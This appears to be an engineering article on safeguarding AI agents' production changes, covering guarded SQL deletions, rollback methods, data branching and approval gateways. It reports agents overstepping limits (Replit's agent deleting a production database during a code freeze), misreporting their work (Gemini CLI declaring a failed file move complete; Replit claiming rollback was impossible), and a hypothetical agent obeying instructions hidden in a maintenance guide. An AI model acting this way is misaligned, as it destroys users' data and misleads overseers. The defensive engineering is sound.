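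A branch with real rows shows whether a migration fails on existing data, so it would expose the fault in the tutorial's required email column. Atlas instead simulates changes on a development database, often a fresh container without any rows. That catches invalid SQL, and Atlas' *Declarative Schema Migrations* says its analysis can also flag changes that may fail because of existing data.

Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would duplicate the production database, apply the migration to the duplicate and report the outcome. He says a team will then know "with certainty" whether the migration is safe, but that claim is too strong. The one-line rename from `mail` to `email` would pass this trial because no version 42 pods would be querying the duplicate.

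No customers use the copy of the production database, so a type change that rewrites a table in four minutes there may take far longer on the busy production server. The shop can't use the table in the meantime. In production, the migration may also have to wait for a running report before it gets its lock, which doesn't happen on the copy. The team can time the migration on a full-size copy, but the real run still needs a lock timeout, and someone should look for long-running queries just before it starts.

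The copy may also lack some production data, because customers keep adding rows after the team makes it. A script that replaces personal details with invented ones may remove the values that would make the migration fail. For instance, two customers with the same email address would block the creation of a unique index in production, but the copy won't contain the duplicate if the script invents a different address for each customer.

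An unmasked copy avoids that problem but exposes real customer data to the agent. The team should also check that the copy's passwords differ from the original's. If they don't, an agent with a login for the copy may need only the production address to get into the live database.

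## Deleting and correcting live data

A faulty migration often stops with an error, but a faulty `DELETE` or `UPDATE` usually succeeds, and the team may find out days later that it changed the wrong rows. Suppose the shop wants to remove accounts that nobody has logged into for two years, and an agent proposes this statement:

```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE last_login < now() - interval '2 years';
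```

As in the earlier example of abandoned accounts, a reviewer can't tell from the SQL which rows it will delete.

### What the statement leaves out

The matching rows can also change before the run, here because more accounts pass the two-year mark each day. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in data pipelines, where a job that failed yesterday may succeed today with no change to its code.

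The statement can affect other tables too. If the `addresses` table refers to `accounts` with the rule `ON DELETE CASCADE`, PostgreSQL deletes every address that belongs to a deleted account. It reports only the number of deleted accounts, so nobody sees how many addresses went with them. This query lists the tables that refer directly to `accounts`:

```sql
SELECT conrelid::regclass AS table_name, confdeltype
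FROM pg_constraint
WHERE contype = 'f' AND confrelid = 'accounts'::regclass;
```

A `c` in the second column marks a cascade. The team has to repeat the query for each table with a cascade, because other tables may depend on it.

A deletion can also set off a trigger, a small program that the database runs when a row changes. For example, a trigger on `accounts` might queue an email telling the owner that the account has closed. The database copies the deletion to its replicas, usually within seconds, so they do not protect against a wrong deletion.

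### From preview to final check

The team can make up for these gaps by showing the approver the affected rows and stopping the run if those rows have changed. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

1. **Run the condition as a read-only query.** The agent can do this with its read-only database role. It replaces `DELETE` with `SELECT count(*)` and finds 12,400 accounts. It also counts the rows that would go by cascade, here 18,600 addresses.

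2. **Record the count and a sample.** The sample might show 20 random accounts with their last login and last order, and leave out names and addresses. A small sample catches a badly wrong condition but can easily miss a rare error. If 1 percent of the matching accounts are still in use, a random sample of 20 has only about an 18 percent chance of including one. A query that looks for the error directly is more reliable:

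```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM accounts a
WHERE last_login < now() - interval '2 years'
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders o
              WHERE o.account_id = a.id
                AND o.created_at > now() - interval '2 years');
```

If this returns anything but 0, some "abandoned" accounts have recent orders, and the login dates are probably wrong.

3. **Have a person approve the statement, the count and the sample together.** The approval also sets a tolerance, because the count will change a little before the run. With 5 percent, the run may go ahead if it finds between 11,780 and 13,020 accounts. The team can choose the tolerance by running the count on several days and seeing how much it normally varies.

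4. **Copy the affected rows.** The copy includes the addresses, and it should be somewhere the agent can't delete it.

5. **Delete in batches of 1,000, each in its own transaction.** Each transaction then holds its locks only briefly, and replicas have time to keep up.

6. **Stop if the count is outside the approved range.** The script checks this immediately before the first deletion.

7. **Check the result.** The team compares the number of deleted rows with the copy and looks at any account that the script skipped.

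Some products already include parts of this. Alibaba Cloud's *Standard data change* describes a ticket system in which requesters enter the number of rows they expect to affect, and tells them to get the exact number from a `COUNT` query. The system also estimates the number and shows a red warning if the two differ. The warning appears before the ticket goes to the approver, so it can't catch rows that start to meet the change's conditions afterwards.

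Alibaba Cloud's *Change data without locking tables* describes a batch mode that splits a change into short transactions, each of which releases its locks immediately. According to Alibaba Cloud, batching also avoids a limit on log entries that can make a very large statement fail. The batch mode handles only simple statements on a single table, so a `DELETE` that joins two tables needs a separate script.

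### The guard in SQL

This PostgreSQL script copies the accounts, checks the count and then deletes:

```sql
-- Part 1: copy the rows and check the count
BEGIN;
CREATE TABLE archive.accounts_purge_17 AS
  SELECT * FROM accounts
  WHERE last_login < now() - interval '2 years';

DO $$
DECLARE n bigint;
BEGIN
  SELECT count(*) INTO n FROM archive.accounts_purge_17;
  IF n NOT BETWEEN 11780 AND 13020 THEN
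    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Approved 11780 to 13020 rows, found %', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
COMMIT;

-- Part 2: delete the copied rows in batches of 1,000
DO $$
DECLARE
  ids bigint[];
  last_id bigint := 0;
BEGIN
  LOOP
    SELECT array_agg(id), max(id) INTO ids, last_id
    FROM (SELECT id FROM archive.accounts_purge_17
          WHERE id > last_id ORDER BY id LIMIT 1000) AS batch;
    EXIT WHEN ids IS NULL;

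    DELETE FROM accounts
    WHERE id = ANY(ids)
      AND last_login < now() - interval '2 years';
    COMMIT;
  END LOOP;
END $$;
```

The second part deletes only accounts that are in the copy, so the script can't remove more accounts than the guard counted. That part also repeats the original condition, which spares anyone who logs in while the script is running. The program that runs the script must stop at the first error. In `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line tool, the setting for this is `ON_ERROR_STOP`. Otherwise, if the first part fails, the second could delete accounts based on an old copy with the same name. A full version would copy the addresses too.

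Suppose the approver accepts the 12,400 accounts on Tuesday. That night, an engineer runs an unrelated backfill that replaces every empty `last_login` with 1 January 1970. The shop's mobile app has never recorded logins, so 297,600 active customers had an empty value. The condition didn't match them on Tuesday because PostgreSQL doesn't treat an empty value as earlier than any date, but on Wednesday it matches them too, which brings the total to 310,000 accounts.

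The script copies the 310,000 rows, finds that the count is too high and raises an error. PostgreSQL undoes the copy, and no customer loses an account. Without the guard, the statement, unchanged since review, would have deleted 25 times as many accounts as the approver had seen.

An agent that reads this error might respond by raising the limit to 310,000, so the limits have to be part of what the person approved. After the team corrects the dates, the condition matches 12,460 accounts on Thursday. The script works through them in 13 batches and deletes 12,457, skipping three whose owners log in during the run.

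The final check should confirm that those three accounts exist and that each has a recent login. Checking only that the old accounts are gone would miss many kinds of failure. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but carried on as if it existed, and the files were lost. It then listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete.

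If a batched run fails halfway, some rows are deleted and others are not, but the copy lets the team resume or reverse the work. For a correction to a few hundred rows, a single transaction is simpler. The script runs the `UPDATE`, checks the number of changed rows and rolls everything back if that number is wrong.

### GitLab's deletion on the wrong server

People made this kind of mistake well before agents did. GitLab, which hosts code repositories, lost about six hours of its customers' data on 31 January 2017. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the incident in unusual detail.

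GitLab.com ran on a primary database server, db1, and a secondary, db2, which copied db1's changes. That evening the load on db1 rose, apparently mostly because of spam. Part of the load came from a background job that was trying to delete a GitLab employee's account and all its associated data. Staff had accidentally scheduled the account for removal after a troll reported the employee for abuse.

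By about 23:00 UTC the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, because the primary had already discarded log files that the secondary still needed. To rebuild the secondary, engineers emptied its data directory and tried to copy the database over again, but the copying tool hung without any useful message. Changing two settings and restarting the database didn't help. At about 23:30 one engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files behind and went to empty the directory again, but ran the command on the primary instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

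The secondary was empty too, so the team turned to its backups. The daily backup job had been failing because it used version 9.2 of PostgreSQL's backup tool on a version 9.6 database. It sent an email at each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers. The team recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken six hours earlier for a test. Copying it back took about 18 hours because it was on slow disks. GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts.

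A preview would probably have prevented this. The directory on db2 should have been almost empty, since the engineers had just cleared it, and a read-only check of its size would have shown hundreds of gigabytes. A script can also refuse to run on the wrong machine:

```bash
[ "$(hostname -f)" = "db2.cluster.gitlab.com" ] || exit 1
```

GitLab planned to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using, but it put most of its effort into recovery, with hourly snapshots, automated restore tests and a named owner for data safety. It argued, fairly, that blocking particular commands protects only against those commands. But an agent can run a wrong command on many servers before anyone notices, so a team with agents needs such blocks as well.

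### Ways of undoing a change

With soft deletion, the program marks a row as deleted and hides it, for instance by filling in a `deleted_at` column. One of GitLab's follow-up tasks was to stop hard-deleting users reported for spam. Undoing a soft deletion takes one `UPDATE` if the script also marked each row with the ID of the run. However, every query in the program has to skip the marked rows, and a report that includes them will count customers who have left. Soft deletion doesn't help after a wrong `UPDATE`, because the old values are gone.

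Saved copies of rows can be used to undo both deletions and corrections. Bytebase's *Data Rollback* describes a feature that copies the affected rows before an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` and can generate the SQL to restore them. The feature doesn't work for files that mix schema changes with data changes, and it can't reverse an `UPDATE` on a table without a primary key. According to Bytebase, the "Skip backup errors" setting lets a change go ahead even if the copy fails. A team should leave that setting off for changes an agent proposes.

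Bytebase also cautions that cascades, triggers and sequences make handwritten reversals error-prone. Restoring the shop's accounts would not restore their addresses unless someone had copied those too. A trigger that welcomes new customers might send 12,457 welcome emails during the restore. After a wrong `UPDATE`, the saved copy may also be out of date. A customer who had since changed their phone number would get the old one back, so the reversal should skip rows edited after the run.

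Some services can reconstruct the old rows from the database's log of changes, even if nobody made a copy. Alibaba Cloud's free tier covers changes from the last 30 minutes. Its paid tiers cover up to 168 hours, or up to 730 days if the customer pays to keep the logs.

Point-in-time recovery uses a full backup and the log of later changes to rebuild the whole database as it was at a chosen moment. Engineers normally restore it next to the live database and copy the missing rows across, because replacing the live database would discard every order placed since that moment. GitLab wasn't archiving its database log in 2017. An archive would have allowed this kind of recovery and let the secondary database catch up without anyone having to empty a directory.

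| Method | What it restores | Main weakness | After a legal erasure request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Hidden rows, at once | No help after a wrong `UPDATE` | The data is still there |
| Saved row copies | The copied rows | May overwrite newer edits | Someone must delete the copy too |
| Undo from the change log | Changed rows, without a prepared copy | Works only while the logs last | Old values remain in the logs |
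| Point-in-time recovery | The whole database, usually as a second copy | Slow, and engineers must pick out the rows | Erased people reappear |

The last column matters because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to erase a person's data. Soft-deleted rows and saved copies still contain that data. Bytebase stores its copies in the customer's own database and never purges them automatically, so the team has to set a date for deleting them. The team should also keep a list of erased account IDs and erase those accounts again after restoring from an older backup. The company's lawyers should determine how long backups may keep erased data.

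None of these methods can undo what other systems have already done with the wrong data. As Vanlightly points out, nobody can make a recipient unread an email. If a nightly export has cancelled 300 orders with the shop's delivery company, restoring the rows won't send the parcels. A waiting period helps. The shop could soft-delete the accounts, hide them for two weeks so that customers can complain, and only then delete them permanently.

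Recovery also shouldn't depend on the agent that caused the damage. Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

### Reviewing the data itself

Several companies want to make data reviewable like code. Dolt is a SQL database with branches, commits and merges like Git's. DoltHub, which makes it, shows an agent changing rows on a new branch while the live data stays the same. A person then queries a table of differences and either merges the branch or drops it. If the change turns out to be wrong after the merge, one command reverts it.

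The reviewer of a data diff sees rows before and after the change. Suppose the shop has customers listed under both "UK" and "GB", and an agent sets the country to "GB" wherever it begins with "uk" in upper or lower case. The statement looks harmless, but the diff shows the problem:

| Change | Account | Country before | Country after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | 1041 | UK | GB |
| Modified | 2217 | uk | GB |
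| Modified | 3380 | Ukraine | GB |

A reviewer would spot the error among three rows but might well miss it among 9,000. DoltHub's *Safe Agent Writes in Workbench Demo* (2025) claims that its interface displays diffs instantly even on tables of 26 million rows, but a person can't read a diff of that size. Grouping the changes by old and new value would reduce the 9,000 rows to three lines. The agent can produce the same summary on an ordinary database by running a `GROUP BY` query in the preview, which gives a team much of the benefit without a new database.

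DoltHub (2025) also argues that pressing "Approve" moves the blame from the agent to the reviewer, and that this improves quality. This responsibility may make reviewers more careful, but it doesn't help them find one wrong row among thousands.

Other tools apply the idea to analytical data, which companies use for reports and machine learning and often store as files in the cloud. lakeFS's *Version Data* describes branches that share the same underlying files, and a setting that blocks direct writes to the main branch. lakeFS also has pull requests, and reviewers can query and test the proposed data before the merge.

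Another company, Bauplan, builds a "lakehouse", a platform that manages files of this kind as database tables. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025), which Bauplan's founders co-wrote, explains why protecting each table separately isn't enough. If a job updates the first two of three tables and then fails, each table is valid on its own, but a report that combines them mixes new data with old. Bauplan therefore runs each job on a temporary branch and publishes either all of the job's tables in a single merge or none of them.

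In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) let agents repair a broken pipeline in this way. A person writes a check that the agent's branch must pass before the merge, and the team can deny the agent permission to merge so that a person has to do it. Some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed to repair the pipeline, but none disrupted the lakehouse. The test covered one simulated fault, a mismatch between software packages, and Tagliabue and Greco present it as a demonstration of feasibility. The check can also miss problems that its author did not anticipate.

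### Where branches stop scaling

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

Bauplan seems to handle the technical load. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *GitLake* that users create hundreds of thousands of new branches a week, 95 percent of them within about 80 milliseconds. They expect human review to become the bottleneck, since agents can produce proposals faster than people can check them. They also found a gap in their safeguards by testing a formal model of the system. A failed job leaves its temporary branch open for debugging, and another agent can start a new branch from it and later merge that branch, including any half-finished tables, into production.

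Databases that serve customers directly have more trouble with branching. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on five kinds of agent workload, and none completed all five at full size within two hours. Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. Dolt created branches much faster, but in the worst case its reads took about 4,000 times as long as Neon's. These tests used up to 1,000 branches at once, far more than a team needs to review one deletion. When only one branch was in use, the number of other branches did not affect Dolt's read speed.

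The choice of database is a bigger obstacle. Ang and colleagues found that only Dolt fully supported both diffs and merges. A team on ordinary PostgreSQL can try a deletion on a Neon branch, but still has to run the statement again on the live data.

Merging is also harder when customers keep writing to the same tables. Bauplan has about ten conflicts per 100,000 merge attempts, but its tables are the output of code, so changes conflict only if people or agents edit the same code at the same time. In the shop's database, a customer might log in and place an order while someone reviews a branch that deletes their account. The merge would then need a rule for which change to keep. The guarded script handles this by rechecking each account's last login at the moment of deletion, so it is the better choice for live customer records.

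## Approving single commands through a gateway

Something still has to log in to production and run the shop's deletion script. The agent shouldn't hold that login, and if an engineer pastes the script into a terminal, nobody can be sure it is the approved version. A command gateway deals with both problems by holding the credential and running the commands itself. It checks each requested command against a policy, waits for a person's approval if the policy requires it, then runs the command and logs it. This is an exact-action approval, which covers only one stated command, target and set of parameters.

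Google built gateways of this kind for its own engineers years before agents could run production commands.

### Zero Touch Prod

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) sets out the rule behind Google's gateways, which requires every change to production to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency procedure known as break-glass access.

The rule is meant to prevent ordinary mistakes. An engineer might try to shut down a service in a cluster with no customers but mistype the cluster's name or use the wrong terminal window, much as GitLab's engineer did in 2017. Another might write a quick script to delete old data, with a faulty wildcard that matches every machine.

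Such slips become likely when many people have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume, for illustration, that each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage. The chance of at least one outage is then about 1.4 percent for a team of 14 and over 75 percent for 1,400 engineers. Likewise, an agent that gets one command in a thousand badly wrong has about a 75 percent chance of making at least one such mistake in 1,400 commands, which a busy agent could run in a few days.

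### How a command passes through the Tool Proxy

Google's engineers do most administrative work with command-line tools, some of which can turn off a server. Adding safeguards to every tool would have been difficult and expensive, so Google wrote one program, the Tool Proxy, that runs the existing tools for them. Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a job on Borg, its cluster manager:

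```bash
tool-proxy-cli --proxy_address admin-proxy borg kill ...
```

1. **Request.** The engineer puts the proxy's name in front of the usual command, which sends the command to the proxy instead of to Borg.
2. **Policy check.** A policy file lists who may run each tool and with which parameters. Here the proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. **Second-person approval.** The policy treats this tool as sensitive, so the proxy waits until someone from a separate group of lead administrators approves. Google calls this multi-party authorization.
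4. **Execution.** The proxy runs the command, waits for it to finish, and returns the exit code and the output.
5. **Log.** The proxy records the request and every check it made.

The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't otherwise bypass the proxy. A gateway for agents needs the same protection, because an agent with a leftover credential could connect directly instead.

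The Tool Proxy can accept almost any command, which makes its policy hard to get right. Google said in 2024 that it prefers to give teams with predictable needs a narrow API with only a few fixed operations. Such an API also suits agents, because a call to "restart this service" has one parameter to check instead of an arbitrary shell command.

### What Google gained and paid

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for the outages in scope, applied them to a sample of incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. They don't give the criteria or the sample's size, and it is easy to overestimate in hindsight how many mistakes a check would have caught. The estimate also covers the whole programme, including better automation and limits on how fast changes spread,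 so approvals alone would presumably have prevented or mitigated fewer.

Google names several drawbacks. Someone has to maintain the proxy and its policies, and a mistake in a policy can let the wrong command through. If the proxy or a service it depends on fails, engineers can't do their work, so Google runs several copies and keeps an emergency route. Some engineers also resist giving up direct access. Czapiński and Wolafka say the savings were much larger than the investment, but a company with ten engineers has fewer outages to prevent and still has to maintain a gateway.

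An attacker could also try to take over the proxy. Google limits the damage by passing on each caller's identity, so no command runs with the proxy's own rights. A gateway that holds production credentials for agents lacks this protection, but the team can compensate by giving the gateway a separate, narrow credential for each kind of operation.

Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* lists weaknesses that the security company often finds in other firms' gateways, including loose limits on parameters, operations that interfere when they run at the same time, and permission lists editable by the people they restrict. The last weakness is easy to recreate with agents when the gateway's policy is in a repository where the agent proposes changes, so the policy file should have its own required reviewer.

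### Three failures between approval and execution

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gateway designed for agents. The paper starts from three ways an action can go wrong after someone has correctly approved it.

Suppose an agent asks to drain `test-node-3`. A node is one machine in a Kubernetes cluster, and draining it moves its pods elsewhere so that engineers can work on the machine. A person approves the request, and the agent receives a permission that it can present to the gateway.

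*Changed parameters.* The agent presents the permission to drain one node but names another, `prod-db-1`, which runs the production database. It may have confused the two nodes, or it may have obeyed instructions that an attacker hid in a maintenance guide. If the gateway checks only that the permission is genuine, it will drain the database node.

A permission can be used twice if two agents working on the same ticket present it to two copies of the gateway at the same moment. The permission is still marked unused when each copy checks it, so both copies run the command. Draining a node twice does little harm, but running the earlier ten-euro payment twice would give every customer twenty euros.

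If the connection times out after the gateway sends a command but before the response arrives, the agent can't tell whether the command took effect. It tries again, and a command that isn't idempotent may then take effect twice.

The Tool Proxy seems to avoid the first failure because it holds the original request until approval and then runs that same request. The failure arises when the agent holds the permission itself and supplies the parameters later.

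### One drain under KedgeFlow

He and Yu's remedy separates the agent, which proposes actions, from the components that approve them and the gateway that carries them out. For the test node, it would work like this:

1. The agent submits a proposal with two parameters, the node's name and its expected resource version. Kubernetes changes this version whenever the node's record changes. The agent can't edit the proposal afterwards.
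2. A separate service checks the proposal against policy and evidence, which may include automatic tests, monitoring data or a person's review. A line in the agent's request claiming that someone has approved it doesn't count.
3. If the proposal passes, the service issues a signed grant. This is a permission that names the caller, the action, both parameters and an expiry time. Any change to the grant makes its signature invalid.
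4. The agent sends the grant and the request to the gateway, which compares them. A request for `prod-db-1` fails here.
5. The gateway claims the grant's single-use allowance. All copies of the gateway share one record of allowances, and the store can mark each as used only once, so a second agent with the same grant gets a refusal.
6. The gateway obtains a credential for this target only, checks that the policy still applies, and sends the command.
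7. The target checks a condition, called a guard, in the same step as it makes the change. Here the node's version must still be the approved one.
8. The gateway records the result. If no reply comes, it records the outcome as unknown, and the allowance stays used.

The last rule prevents blind retries. The gateway can later query the target for the outcome, but the query never resends the command. The gateway changes "unknown" to "committed" only if the target reports a result tied to this particular attempt. Finding the node drained isn't enough, because someone else may have drained it. A second attempt needs a new approval and evidence that the first had no effect and can't take effect later.

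Because of this caution, an outcome may stay unknown indefinitely, and an attempt uses up its allowance even if it failed before reaching the target. Someone then has to approve the same command again, probably with less attention than the first time.

The guard is also harder to provide for a real drain than for a single change. `kubectl drain` first closes the node to new pods and then evicts the existing ones, so checking the node's version protects only the first step. For the evictions, Kubernetes offers a PodDisruptionBudget, which sets how many copies of a service must stay available. Kubernetes refuses an eviction that would leave fewer.

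A disruption budget also helps with a case that KedgeFlow doesn't yet handle. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three nodes and needs two of them, where two agents each have a valid approval to drain a different node. Both approvals were reasonable when people gave them, but carrying out both drains would leave one node. Single-use allowances don't help, since each agent has its own. He and Yu leave this to a future system of shared reservations. If the service runs one pod per node, a budget that requires two available pods would already stop the second drain until a replacement pod is ready.

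### What the tests cover

He and Yu built a working version of the gateway and tested whether simultaneous requests could use an allowance twice. Groups of 32 or 128 clients competed for each of 82 allowances, for a total of 6,560 attempts. Exactly one client succeeded for each allowance. In a separate test, 32 calls reached the gateway at once with the same grant, and the target made only one change.

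Other tests altered the target or the parameters after approval, and the gateway refused each request without using up the allowance. In the lost-response test, the target made the change but returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second call, even though that call had a new request ID.

He and Yu ran all of these tests on one computer, with a mock target instead of a real cluster or database. A script stood in for the misled agent, so the results don't show how often a real agent would attempt these things. The tests also didn't include crashes of the shared store or the gateway partway through a command, which is when real systems are most likely to lose track of a permission. The tests therefore support the design's logic but can't show how well it would work in production.

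In one test with a deliberately permissive policy, the approval step issued a valid grant for a harmful drain, and the gateway carried it out. Better engineering won't remove this limit. The design also treats two separate approvals of the same action as two permissions, so a person who approves a duplicate request causes a duplicate effect.

### A smaller version

He and Yu don't claim to have invented the individual parts. They use etcd, the store that Kubernetes itself relies on, for the shared record, and an existing standard, OAuth token exchange, for the target's credential. A small team can get much of the protection with a table in an ordinary database. The gateway stores each proposed command as a row, and the approver approves that row. To run it, the agent sends only the row's number, and the gateway executes:

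```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = 812
  AND approved_by IS NOT NULL
  AND used_at IS NULL
  AND expires_at > now()
RETURNING command, target;
```

The gateway commits this update and then runs exactly the command that the row contains. The agent can't change the parameters because it never supplies them again. If two requests arrive together, PostgreSQL makes the second wait, finds that the row no longer matches and returns nothing. If the gateway gets no reply from the target, the row stays marked as used and an engineer investigates. The agent must have no write access to the table, or it could approve its own requests.

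This version has no signed grants. A team with a single gateway probably doesn't need them, but they become more useful when one system approves commands and another, run by different people, carries them out.

### How carefully people approve

Exact-action approval ensures that the command that runs is the one that was approved, so the main remaining risk is careless approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent.

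In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate alone, since most of the commands people approve are probably harmless.

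The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result to support a feature that replaces the prompts. An on-call engineer who approves three production commands a week would probably do better. But the decline within a session should concern any team whose approvers see dozens of requests a day.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't indicate what the script does.

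### Fewer prompts

Some products reduce approval fatigue by asking for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the pull request. People seem to engage more with plans, as Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of them, but many of those rejections are presumably about how the user wants the code written and have little to do with danger. A reviewer also can't tell from a plan to "free up capacity in the test cluster" which node the agent will drain. Plan approval works for production only if the plan lists the exact commands, and that list could then be reviewed as a file in a pull request.

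Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they make better decisions about the remaining ones. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for when the agent should ask. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of those actions. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out under these rules.

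People also reduce approval prompts in ways that remove the protection. Anthropic found that 43 percent of active command-line users had a standing rule letting an interpreter such as Python run anything, which is almost the same as allowing every command. A gateway should therefore not offer an "always allow" button. If a command is safe enough to run without approval, someone can add it to the policy through a reviewed change.

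### Risk tiers

Google's policies let harmless commands, such as listing resource use, run without approval and require a second person for commands that delete data or shut down a service. The shop could use four tiers:

| Tier | Example | What the gateway requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read | List the pods on a node | A log entry |
| Small and easy to recover from | Restart one of five healthy pods | An automatic check of the other pods, and a limit per hour |
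| Serious | Drain a production node | One person's approval |
| Irreversible | Delete 12,400 accounts | Two people's approval and a tested backup |

The second tier saves the most attention. Czapiński and Wolafka give examples of checks that a program can make reliably no matter how many requests it handles, such as refusing to stop a service that still has customer traffic or to restart a large share of the machines at once.

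The tier has to depend on the target as well as the command, since the commands to drain a test node and to drain the database node differ by one word. The first tier should also exclude read-only queries that may expose personal data, such as one that lists customers' addresses.

### Automatic classifiers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may run. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For everything else, a fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision.

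In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped an agent inside the company from killing processes on roughly two thousand pods. But in an earlier test on 52 actions from real sessions where an agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17 percent through. In those cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history.

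Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In a gateway, a classifier is most useful as an additional check that can refuse a command or send it to a person. It shouldn't be able to approve a command that the policy says a person must approve.

### Showing the effect of a command

A careful approver can still make the wrong decision if the approval prompt lacks the necessary information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. For example, exporting a customer list is routine unless the agent's next permitted action sends the file outside the company.

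Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called Caper that judges commands by their effects. It runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the workspace, and gives a short report of the effects to a language model, which approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the earlier state. In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

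Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command destroys or overwrites a file, each paired with a harmless version of the same command. Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. The approving model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions without a report of the command's effects, and 1 percent with one.

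The approver in these tests was a model, so the figures don't measure how much a person would improve. But a person who sees only `make migrate` lacks the same information. Caper also works only when the system can undo everything the command did, so it can't try out a cache purge or a drain on the live cluster.

For production commands, the gateway can often run a preview instead. `kubectl drain test-node-3 --ignore-daemonsets --dry-run=server` lists the pods that the drain would evict without evicting them. The row count and sample from the shop's deletion serve the same purpose. The gateway should produce the preview itself, just before it asks for approval, because an agent's summary may be wrong or too persuasive.

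Practitioners' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people can keep approving commands out of habit or pressure to keep moving. The study proposes showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable, which would help approvers decide which actions to review more closely. A warning such as "No backup since Tuesday" is more likely to make someone stop than another long command.

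A team can also measure its own approvers the way Anthropic measured its testers. The gateway occasionally shows them a request with an obvious fault, such as the wrong cluster, and doesn't run it even if they approve it. If people approve these requests, the prompts are too frequent or contain too little information.

### Products and pipelines that supply parts of a gateway

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and fixes problems in Azure. In Review mode, the default, it proposes each infrastructure change and waits for a person to approve or deny it. Read-only commands run immediately. Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that the system enforces this approval for Azure infrastructure operations but not for the agent's other actions, so a team should check which of its own operations are not covered. The team still has to set the agent's permissions narrowly, because the agent can run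 any Azure command they allow.

Teams with agents from several suppliers may prefer a separate policy service. Microsoft has published a proof of concept in which every agent must check with a central service before using a tool. The service allows the action, blocks it, requires approval, or limits the data the agent can see. Microsoft also presents its Agent Control Specification as an open standard for such checks. It covers when an agent's software should check the policy and how it should enforce the result. The rules that determine the result can be written in Cedar, an existing policy language that He and Yu mention. Teams using any of these still need to take the production credential away from the agent.

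Permission prompts in coding agents resemble a gateway less, because they appear in the program that runs the agent, usually on a developer's computer and with that developer's credentials. Their default settings also change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, while runs without a user interface start in manual mode. The gateway should therefore require its own approval whatever mode the agent is in.

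Many teams can start with their existing CI pipeline. A workflow with a protected environment keeps the credential away from the agent and waits for a reviewer to approve the command. The approvals table ensures that each approval can be used only once.

| Part of the gateway | What can supply it | What the team adds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy decision | Cedar, or rules in the pipeline | A tier for each operation and target |
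| Approval | Protected environment, or Azure SRE Agent's Review mode | A preview of the effect |
| Credential | Pipeline secrets, or token exchange | A narrow role for each operation |
| Single use | etcd, or a database table | An expiry time |
| Condition at the target | Disruption budget, or a row-count guard | A check that it covers the whole operation |
| Unknown outcome | The target's own record of the request | A person who investigates before any retry |

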